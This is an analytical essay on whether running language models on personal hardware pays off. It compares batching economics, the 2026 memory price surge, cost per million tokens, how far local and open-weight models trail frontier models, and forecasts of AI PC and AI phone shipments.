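
### How the microprocessor ended Grosch's law

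The evidence for Grosch's law was weak. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting it on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, from points that included log tables and desk calculators, with costs that were "the wildest kind of guesswork". He thought the line had fitted for decades partly because the industry used it to set prices. Kenneth Knight's data on computers from 1953 to 1961 show economies of scale close to Grosch's figure, but Shape of Code notes that the match disappears when each year is fitted separately. Whatever the reason prices followed the law, sharing a big machine was cheaper for buyers as long as they did.

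Then manufacturers learned to put a whole processor on one chip and mass-produce it. Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited*, from 1985, found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size but not between small and large ones. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the time. In 1987 Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* concluded that no economies of scale remained, so a dollar bought about the same computing in a machine of any size. A letter in *ACM forum* objected that Mendelson had assumed this conclusion from the start.

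Grosch did not give up the law either. He argued that a cheap small computer soon needed disks, more memory, a printer and software, which made the whole system costly. But Shape of Code dates the end of the argument to the early 1990s, when microprocessors had become so much better value that they displaced older kinds of processor. Large computers remained in use, but they were built from the same chips. Gordon Bell's *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) described clusters of microprocessors running up to a million streams of work at once. The owner of such a cluster still gets bulk discounts and spreads fixed costs over more machines, but these savings are much smaller than a square law would give.

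### Why language models are cheaper to share

Language models have brought back a large economy of scale, and the cause is memory. To write one token, the chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. It does little arithmetic with each weight, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. This sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes. The chip has to read all the weights to generate each token, so a laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second can generate at most ten tokens a second. A faster processor would not raise this limit unless the memory were faster too.

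A server has the same limit for each pass through the weights, but it can use one pass for many people. If 64 users are waiting for their next token, the server reads the 15 gigabytes once and does the arithmetic for all 64, which engineers call batching. The laptop gets one token from the same amount of reading because its owner is the only user.

Batching greatly lowers the cost per token. Suppose a data-centre chip reads 3,000 gigabytes a second and rents for $2 an hour, the rate that *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) used for NVIDIA's H100. It can read the model's 15 gigabytes 200 times a second, producing one token per user each time. With one user, that makes 720,000 tokens an hour, at $2.78 per million. With 64 users, it makes up to 46 million, at about four cents per million. Real servers fall short of this, but at a third of the maximum the cost is still only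 13 cents per million.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, unlike when writing an answer, a chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, so it uses each weight many times each time it loads it from memory, and arithmetic limits its speed. One person with a long prompt can therefore keep a chip busy without batching. A laptop is at a disadvantage at this stage only because its processor is slower. This matters for agents because they read long files and write short commands.

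### Where batching stops helping

Erdil gives a formula for the largest useful batch. For short conversations, the time per round of tokens is whichever of these is longer:

reading time = pN ÷ B

arithmetic time = 2Nb ÷ C

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the calculations the chip can do per second. Only the arithmetic time grows with b, and it equals the time to read the weights when b = pC ÷ 2B. Beyond that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer without making tokens any cheaper. For a chip that does 900 trillion calculations and reads 3 trillion bytes a second, that point is 300 users with 16-bit weights and 75 with 4-bit weights.

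In practice the gains fade earlier. For every conversation, the chip also keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which it has to read back to write the next one. Unlike the weights, this cache can't be shared between users. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, measured the effect on an H100 running a small model with 2.7 billion weights. The chip produced 225 tokens a second with one request at a time and 7,607 with 256 at once, only 34 times as many. Up to about 32 requests, adding more barely slowed the others. After that the chip was still waiting for memory, mostly to read the caches.

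A chip's memory must hold the caches as well as the weights. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of an 80-gigabyte chip holding 64 gigabytes of weights. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens needs 2 gigabytes of cache, so the chip can serve only eight at once. Two such chips sharing one copy of the weights would have 96 gigabytes left, enough for 48 conversations. Twice the hardware could therefore serve six times as many users, although *FlashAccel* warns that communication between chips adds cost and complexity.

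Unlike the economy of scale in Grosch's law, this one has a limit. A university or large office with a few dozen people using an ordinary model at any moment could get much of the saving from its own server, but one person at home cannot.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so a machine with a single user reads just 1.8% of them at a time. This makes sparse models much faster on a personal machine, provided the whole model fits in memory. Batching different users' tokens together helps less at first, because the tokens need different experts. If 64 tokens picked their experts at random, together they would need about 68% of the experts, or 38 times as much reading as one token. Batching would then save only about 40% of the reading per token, compared with 98% for an ordinary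 model.

With very large batches, a server already reads every expert, so extra users add only arithmetic, and little of it because each token uses few weights. Kimi K3 has 27 times as many weights in total as it uses per token, which by Erdil's formula raises the largest useful batch from 75 to about 2,000. Sparse models therefore suit a single user with plenty of memory and a provider with thousands of customers, but not an office server whose number of users falls in between.

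### The memory shortage of 2026

Personal machines built for large models went on sale just as memory became very expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM, the main type of working memory, had risen from 20–30 cents per gigabit to about $2 by October 2026. Makers' DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, while the amount of memory they shipped rose only about 4%. In September, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) reported that the German laptop maker Schenker was raising its prices.

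A machine with 128 gigabytes contains 1,024 gigabits, so at these average prices its memory went from roughly $250 to $2,000. This increase raised the price of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop for running AI. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, notes that it launched at $3,999 and was still available for close to that in September. In October the price rose to $6,995. NVIDIA's partners began selling a 64-gigabyte version for $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the 128-gigabyte version's launch price.

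On the smaller version, the 60 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b would leave almost no memory for the operating system and the cache. Funk points out that buyers can link several machines to run bigger models, but they would then be paying for at least two. AMD's rival, the Ryzen AI Halo, had 128 gigabytes and cost $3,999 when *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported its launch in June, before NVIDIA's price increase. The new laptops with NVIDIA's chips cost up to $6,000, according to Ackerman.

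The memory shortage raises costs for data centres too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But data centres share their memory among many users. In the example from *FlashAccel*, eight users share 80 gigabytes, or 10 each, while one person running the same model at home would need 66. A data centre can also reassign a user's memory to someone else as soon as that user stops typing.

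### Cost per million tokens

A home machine is idle most of the time. Someone who uses it to generate text for an hour a day uses 4% of its capacity but has paid for all of it. The table shows how this affects the cost of running a sparse model with 5 billion active weights at 4 bits each, which requires reading 2.5 gigabytes per token. These desktops read about 250 gigabytes a second, enough for at most 100 tokens a second, and the table assumes they reach 50. It also assumes that the machine lasts four years and draws 200 watts while working, and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

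| Use per day | Tokens written in four years | AMD, 128 GB, $3,999 (June 2026) | NVIDIA, 128 GB, $6,995 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 263 million | $15.40 per million | $26.80 per million |
| 8 hours | 2.1 billion | $2.10 | $3.50 |
| 24 hours | 6.3 billion | $0.80 | $1.30 |

Electricity accounts for only 17 cents of each figure, so energy efficiency, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured, hardly affects the result.

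Developers and companies often pay by the token to use a provider's model through an API, which connects it to their own software. Erdil cites 2024 prices of about 20 cents per million tokens for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 cents for one with 70 billion. Providers were charging less than twice what it cost to rent the chips, so most of the saving from batching went to customers. Prices may have risen since then because memory has become more expensive. But even if the larger model now cost ten times as much, or $9 per million tokens, it would be cheaper than either desktop used for an hour a day.

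That comparison counts only the tokens a model writes, but providers usually charge for the tokens it reads as well. An agent might read 20 tokens for every one it writes. At 90 cents per million for both, its owner would pay about $19 per million tokens written, more than the AMD machine costs when used for an hour a day. The home machine would need extra time to read those tokens, but the only extra cost would be electricity. Buying hardware therefore makes most sense for long agent tasks.

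Another estimate for heavily used, owned hardware is similar. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes a $30,000 server that runs gpt-oss-120b at 220 tokens a second, eight hours a day, 22 days a month. Over four years, the server costs about $4.50 per million tokens before electricity. The study concluded that owned hardware pays off mainly under sustained, heavy use.

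Most individuals pay by subscription, and Ackerman puts the usual range at $20 to $200 a month. If the $20 plan is enough for someone, the AMD desktop would take about 17 years to pay for itself and the NVIDIA one about 30. Compared with a $200 plan, the AMD desktop would take 20 months and the NVIDIA one just under three years. These figures assume the local model is good enough to replace the plan entirely, because someone who keeps the subscription for harder questions saves nothing.

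### What the owner of a device already has

All these figures include the price of a machine, which isn't an extra expense for people who already own one. For them, a million tokens from the NVIDIA desktop costs 17 cents in electricity. Buyers can also attribute part of the price to other uses, since Ackerman expects the new laptops to be good for games and video work.

Most consumer laptops have only 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Ackerman. That leaves room for a model with perhaps 8 billion weights, which takes up 4 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 4 bits. In 2024, a provider already charged about 20 cents per million tokens for such a model. At that price, someone who generates 5 million tokens a month would save at most a dollar a month by running it locally.

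The saving from running a model on the device matters much more to a company that would otherwise pay for all its users than to any one user. Suppose a company builds AI into a free app with 100 million users, each generating 10,000 tokens a day. At 20 cents per million tokens, the company would pay a provider $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. If the model runs on the users' phones instead, the company pays nothing for those tokens, while each user pays a little for electricity and loses a little battery life. A phone maker deciding what to switch on by default faces the same calculation, so it has a stronger financial reason to choose local AI than any of its customers do.

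Cost per token leaves out other advantages that some people will pay for. Ackerman argues that for many the real attraction of a local model is privacy, since their data stays on the machine and no company trains a model on it. Owners also know in advance what they will spend, choose which model they run, and can use it without an internet connection. The NVIDIA desktop costs $146 a month over four years, so someone who buys it when a $20 monthly plan would be adequate pays an extra $126 a month for these advantages. A law firm with confidential files might consider that cheap, but a student probably would not.

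Either a device or a data centre can be faster, depending on the length of the output. A local model avoids the network delay, which helps with word suggestions or voice commands, where the output is a few tokens. But a device that generates ten tokens a second takes 50 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, which the data-centre chip in the earlier example could finish in under three seconds.

### What would tip the balance

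Cheaper memory would help, but not enough to make a dedicated machine a bargain for casual users. If the NVIDIA desktop went back to $3,999, it would still cost $83 a month over four years. Memory prices are also unlikely to fall soon. On November 18, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would keep rising through 2027, although more slowly each quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges compound to a further rise of 8% to 31% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

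TrendForce expects memory prices to fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026), while memory makers expect the shortage to last longer. Neither forecast deserves much confidence. TechRadar notes that only 12 days before the Seoul figures, TrendForce had said that price increases should speed up in early 2027. Memory was also among the technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond found hardest to predict.

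Smaller models would change the cost comparison more than cheaper memory would, because halving the number of weights halves the memory a model needs and, by the bandwidth formula, doubles its speed on the same machine. The largest change would come when a model that people find good enough fits in the memory of the laptop or phone they already have, because the comparison would then no longer include the cost of hardware.

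Subscriptions would have to become several times more expensive for cost alone to justify buying a machine. Over four years, the AMD desktop breaks even with a subscription that costs about $84 a month, and the NVIDIA desktop with one that costs about $147. A provider can also raise the real price by giving less for the same money, which Ackerman compares to shrinkflation. Heavy users would notice that first, and buying a machine is already close to paying off for them.

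Scarce data-centre capacity could force providers to raise subscription prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* estimated in June 2026 that the number of tokens the world's data centres can serve was growing by a factor of three to four a year, while demand was growing by a factor of about ten. If that continues, providers will have to charge more, tighten their limits or make people wait. But the same demand has made memory expensive. TechRadar reports that agents need ordinary DRAM as well as the special memory attached to AI chips, so data centres now compete directly with PC makers for supply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers, and later said people had taken this out of context. A shortage that raises subscription prices will therefore tend to raise the price of new home machines too, and will most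 help people who bought memory before its price rose.

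## How far models on personal hardware trail the strongest models

Buying a machine to replace a subscription pays off only if the models that fit on it are good enough. A common measure is capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some level and another class of model reaching it. The most quoted lag, three or four months, is between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which need a data centre. Models that fit on a laptop or a gaming PC are further behind, with estimates ranging from six months to several years.

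### Open-weight models against closed models

The usual way to measure the lag is to find how long ago a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

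The measured lag depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November, and its lag will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Lags at release have also varied. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The method can't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. That model is Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 368 no open-weight model had matched. Raschka adds that labs may have reached all these scores earlier with private models.

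Epoch AI measures the lag on its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), and averages the result over several months. In May 2026, it found that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had found a lag of three months.

These figures are less exact than they look. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. At the bottom of that range it would have been no better than GPT-5, then eight months old, and at the top it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, released the month before. The errors for different models are probably correlated, so the lag is more certain than those ranges imply, but a change from three months to four could easily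 be noise.

That makes trends in the lag hard to extend. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open-weight models would catch up on that date. Raschka measured the lag that day and found that open-weight models were still 93 days behind.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, using a version of the index for that field, and at about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. On narrow hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was only as good as Opus 4.5, released seven months before it.

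Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. One way to measure the lag is to set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and record when a closed model and then an open-weight model first passed each one. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, this gave a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train on the public questions or similar ones, perhaps unintentionally.

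Other causes may have exaggerated the difference. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private questions, which could have inflated closed models' scores. Even so, a forecaster who needs one number for real work should probably assume more than four months.

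### Models that fit on a personal machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at what people could run on a single top gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The best models that fit matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI used four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions;
- MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects;
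- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests;
- LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

An Alibaba Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about seven months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

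A later Qwen model gives a similar result. Its 35 billion weights take up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and its hosted version scored 144.9 on the capabilities index in February 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the period. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with nearly all of the gain after March 2025. A 27-billion-weight model that takes up only 15 gigabytes scored 46, one point less than the best model that fit in 128 gigabytes. These scores come from full-precision versions run in data centres, and compressing a model to 4 bits for a laptop typically lowers its score by one to three points.

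The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. That rate would give a score of 102 by then, but the index has a maximum of 100. The exponential curve for home computers also soon gives impossible results. In addition, a score of 40 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

In July 2026 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, estimated that models on personal hardware trail the strongest models by years. Epoch AI's estimate is 6 to 12 months. The two estimates may differ because of the hardware, the tasks and the growing size of the leading models.

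An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory and needs a desktop PC, while most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory in total. This difference matters less on exam questions than one might expect. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-weight model from May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from eight months earlier.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Exam questions are short and have one right answer, so developers can train small models on many similar ones. None of Epoch AI's four measures from 2025 is a good test of whether a model can repair software for several hours.

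Leading open-weight models have also become too large for personal machines. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B needed about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, or 1.6 times the memory of the best MacBook Pro. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 11 times. When an open-weight model of this size matches a closed one, owners of personal machines still have to wait for a much smaller model that is as good.

One forecast suggests that this wait will be long. Ahmad Osman, a conference speaker, predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he considers this conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models in AISI's tests. If Osman is right, the models that a gaming card can run will by then be about two years behind the frontier, at least in cybersecurity.

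### How many questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured what share of questions local models can answer, instead of how many months they trail. Their 88.7% is the best-known figure in favour of local AI, but it depends on the questions they chose and how they judged the answers. They tested more than 20 local models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active weights, on 500,000 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 exam questions. An answer to a reasoning or exam question counted as a success if it agreed with a reference answer. For the chat messages, another AI model judged whether the answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, then a leading open-weight model.

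A question counts towards the 88.7% if at least one of the 20 local models answered it successfully. A home user doesn't have 20 models and a way to tell which one is right. The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in the study, averaged 80%, so the local models together beat it only because they had so many attempts. If 20 models guessed at random on a multiple-choice question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Two of the four sets of questions are exams. They make up less than 4% of the questions, but the 88.7% is close to a plain average of the four sets.

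The table shows single models, which better indicate what one person would get. The memory figures come from the formula for 4-bit weights.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Questions answered, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Data centre only | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 71.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 GB | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 57.5% |
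| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 49.6% |

Compressing a Qwen3 model from 16 bits to 4 lowers its score by about five percentage points, so someone whose computer has little memory would get slightly worse results than the table suggests. Still, gpt-oss-20b fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and scored only about five points lower than a model that needs a $4,000 machine.

Local models did much better at chat than at reasoning. The best model succeeded on 89% of the chat messages but only 65% of the reasoning questions. At least one local model could handle 99% of the chat messages about architecture and engineering, but only 41% of the reasoning questions in that field. On the hardest group of reasoning questions, local models failed about 95% of the time, hardly better than two years earlier.

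The best local model of 2023 answered 23% of the questions, and the best of 2024 answered 49%. Part of this rise came from allowing larger models, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues changed the machine from a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory in 2023 to an Apple desktop with 128 in 2025. Someone who kept the same computer would have seen less improvement.

The study's title refers to accuracy divided by the power the chip draws. This rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Data-centre chips were still more efficient. With the same Qwen3 models and one question at a time, NVIDIA's B200 achieved about 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the Apple machine. It also finished sooner, so for Qwen3-8B it achieved 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy. Answering 64 questions at once improved accuracy per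 unit of energy by another factor of 12, giving the data centre a combined advantage of about 27 to one for the same model.

Data centres often run much larger models, though. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, with software sending each one to either a small model on an Apple machine or Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the software chose correctly 80% of the time, energy use fell by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending everything to the large model. They attribute these savings mainly to the smaller models rather than the hardware. A provider could therefore save at least as much energy by running the small models in its own data centre.

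The main study's questions had no follow-ups and were at most 32,000 characters long, so it did not cover long conversations, large documents or agents that use tools. In a small additional test of 245 agent tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 running on the 128-gigabyte Apple machine completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks and 14.2% of the general assistant tasks. The same model on a data-centre server scored about two percentage points higher on each and was about 11 times as fast. Moving the model to a personal machine therefore reduced its accuracy only slightly, but the test included no closed model, so it does not measure how far local agents trail the strongest models.

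### Whether small models will catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, expects a few companies or countries to dominate if only big models have advanced abilities. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely, giving better tools to poorer countries and also to cybercriminals. Thompson and his colleagues argue that small models will catch up because scaling up brings diminishing returns.

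Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A common formula is

loss = floor + A ÷ C^α

where C is the amount of computing that goes into training, A is a constant, and the floor is the loss that no amount of computing can remove. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.15, a thousand times as much computing cuts the part above the floor by a factor of only 2.8.

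Suppose a poor developer's model is 1.00 above the floor, and a rich developer with a thousand times as much computing has a model 0.35 above it. The gap is 0.65. Then better chips and methods give both developers the equivalent of a thousand times as much computing. The poor developer's model is now 0.35 above the floor and the rich developer's is 0.13, so the gap shrinks to about 0.23. Even if the rich developer then uses another thousand times as much computing, the gap is only 0.31. The gap can never be larger than the distance between the poor developer's model and the floor.

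The argument concerns training budgets, but a laptop's memory limits the number of weights a model can have, however much its developer spent on training. Laptop owners can still benefit from large training budgets, since rich developers such as OpenAI and Google also train small models and give them away. Even so, small models will approach the strongest models only if developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same number of weights.

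A more serious objection is that a small gap in loss may lead to a large gap in useful work. Suppose one agent gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9%. Few users would notice the difference on a single question. But on a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the weaker agent succeeds 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but people who give agents longer tasks will still have a reason to pay for the best model.

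Measurements of task length fit this objection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla found that either kind would do for tasks under eight hours. But the report also estimates that task length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months, and if that continues, closed models' advantage will disappear.

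Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also train directly on feedback from their users, a source of data that other developers may lack. It predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation, where a company needs a task done cheaply thousands of times and a better model adds little.

Both sides could be right about different work. The gap tends to close on any fixed set of tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that by December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, on the benchmarks of the time. But people then give the newest models harder work, and the gap opens again on that work.

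### A Claude Fable 5 on an ordinary laptop

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, from June 2026, makes one of the few checkable forecasts of local AI. It projects that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 will fit on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory by early 2029. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to June 2026, so the projection implies a lag of more than two and a half years for an ordinary laptop. That is much closer to Brundage's view than to Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months for a gaming card.

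The projection extends past progress and assumes that open-weight models lag by about four months on benchmarks and that small models will keep improving. It estimates only when benchmark scores will be equal. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which would move the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030.

Pateder assumes laptops will not improve and calls the forecast conservative for that reason. That assumption seemed safer before memory became so expensive. If laptop makers respond by putting less memory in cheap machines, fewer people than expected will own a device that can run the model when it arrives.

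Anyone checking the forecast in 2029 will also have to decide what "as capable as Fable 5" means. Pateder uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose scale has changed more than once, so the forecast should name a version. A private benchmark would be a better test, since developers will have had almost three years to train small models on the public ones.

The strongest models will have improved further by 2029, but for many people this may not matter. Pateder finds that Fable 5 is no better than earlier models at helping to plan a dinner, and expects a smarter model to help little with most people's everyday questions. If so, a model running on a laptop could become good enough for most questions while still trailing the strongest models by years on the long agent tasks that use the most tokens.

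## AI-ready devices sold and local AI actually used

Most forecasts of local AI that include a number and a date predict only how many suitable devices manufacturers will ship. Market research firms have published such forecasts for "AI PCs" and AI phones since early 2024. Shipments don't show how much people use local AI, because a model that fits on a laptop can be good enough for most questions and still go unused. An AI PC is usually a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the processor that runs AI programs without draining the battery quickly. Makers rate NPUs in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), and a PC needs at least 40 TOPS to carry Microsoft's Copilot+ label.

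The rating is a poor guide to how well a PC runs a language model, because memory usually limits how large a model fits and how fast it generates text. To keep its categories clear, IDC (2024) also excluded PCs that have a powerful graphics processor but no NPU, even though some of them are among the best machines for running language models. A gaming desktop might therefore not count, while a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and a weak NPU would.

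### AI PCs, forecast and counted

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) expected makers to ship 54.5 million AI PCs that year, and IDC expected nearly 50 million. In March, Canalys, another market research firm and now part of the larger firm Omdia, forecast 48 million in *AI-capable PCs forecast to make up 40% of global PC shipments* (2024).

All three firms later changed their figures. Gartner published updates in September 2024 and August 2025 (Gartner, 2024, 2025). In early 2025, Canalys lowered its forecast for that year from 40% of shipments to 35%. *Power the Future with an AI-Enabled Workforce* (Huang, 2026) gives IDC's figures from November 2025. In February 2026, Gartner took account of the memory shortage (Gartner, 2026).

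| Firm and date | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2024 | 54.5 million (22%) | | | |
| IDC, February 2024 | Nearly 50 million | | | Over 167 million in 2027 |
| Canalys, March 2024 | 48 million (18%) | Over 100 million (40%) | | 205 million in 2028 |
| Gartner, September 2024 | 43.0 million (17%) | 114.2 million (43%) | | |
| Canalys, early 2025 | 17%, counted | 35% | | |
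| Gartner, August 2025 | 38.1 million (16%), counted | 77.8 million (31%) | 143.1 million (55%) | |
| IDC, November 2025 | 52.9 million (21%), counted | 99.0 million (37%) | 148.9 million (56%) | 191 million in 2027 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | | | Under 50% | 50% in 2028 |

The percentages are shares of all PCs shipped. The first forecasts are hard to score because the firms disagree about how many AI PCs shipped in 2024. IDC's count is 39% higher than Gartner's, and Canalys's falls between them, at 17% of shipments, or about 44 million machines. Gartner's first forecast was 43% too high by its own count but 3% too high by IDC's. Other firms define the categories differently. Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* separates basic from advanced AI PCs and forecasts that the advanced ones alone will reach about 59% of shipments in 2026.

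Gartner's September 2024 forecast for 2025 was 47% higher than the figure it gave eleven months later, when it blamed tariffs and buyers' uncertainty. Canalys may have cut its forecast too soon. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites an Omdia figure of 42.5% for the third quarter of 2025, slightly above the 40% Canalys had first predicted for the year.

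Rising memory prices then disrupted the forecasts for 2026. Gartner had expected AI PCs to reach 55% of the market that year, but in February it postponed the 50% mark to 2028. It also expected total PC shipments to fall by 10.4%, from about 270 million in 2025 (Gartner, 2026) to about 242 million. If fewer than half of those are AI PCs, the total will be below about 121 million, compared with 143 million in the August forecast. Shipments could fall further than Gartner expected, since IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that third-quarter shipments were 20.1% lower than a year earlier, partly because sellers had stocked up before prices rose.

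Even so, these forecasts were much better than the ones for Windows Phone, probably because they depended on a few chipmakers that had already decided to put NPUs in their new processors. Kieren Jessop, an Omdia analyst quoted by Engadget, said that customers go to buy a device "and that device just so happens to have an NPU." Apple made 54% of the AI-capable PCs that Canalys counted in 2024, or roughly 23 million Macs. It had switched the Mac to chips with AI hardware years before, so people and companies got an AI PC by buying a new Mac.

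Forecasters did worse with the more powerful machines, which cost extra. In February 2024, IDC expected PCs with at least 40 TOPS to outsell weaker AI PCs two to one by 2027. By November 2025, it expected 93 million of the more powerful PCs and 98 million of the weaker ones. It counted only 3 million of the more powerful PCs for 2024. According to an IDC figure cited by Engadget, Copilot+ PCs made up 2.3% of Windows machines sold in the first quarter of 2025.

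Gartner also predicted in 2024 that by 2026 AI laptops would be the only laptops large businesses could buy. That looks doubtful, because IT Channel Oxygen, a British trade publication, reported in September 2025 that AI-capable machines were 46% of the laptops sold through European distributors' business channels.

### AI phones

Gartner's February 2024 release defined a GenAI smartphone as one that can run a generative model locally. Its examples of such models were Google's Gemini Nano, Baidu's ERNIE and OpenAI's GPT-4, although GPT-4 ran in data centres. Gartner expected makers to ship 240 million such phones in 2024. Gartner (2025) put the 2024 figure at 260 million and forecast 369 million for 2025.

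Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Shipments to Exceed 400 Million in 2025* (2025) forecast that one in three phones shipped that year would be a GenAI smartphone. Counterpoint's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) reported an actual share of 36%, which works out to about 450 million phones. That is over a fifth more than Gartner's figure, so the firms disagree about phones as well as PCs.

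AI phones' predicted rise to 45% of the market in 2026 is partly due to falling sales of other phones. Counterpoint Research expects total phone shipments to fall by 13.9%, to 1.08 billion, because memory costs have made cheap phones unprofitable. Shipments of AI phones would grow by only about 8%, to 486 million. The extra memory needed for a model's weights keeps their wholesale price above $400, so they cannot easily replace cheap phones. IDC (2024) had forecast 912 million AI phones for 2028, which is 84% of the total shipments Counterpoint Research expects in 2026.

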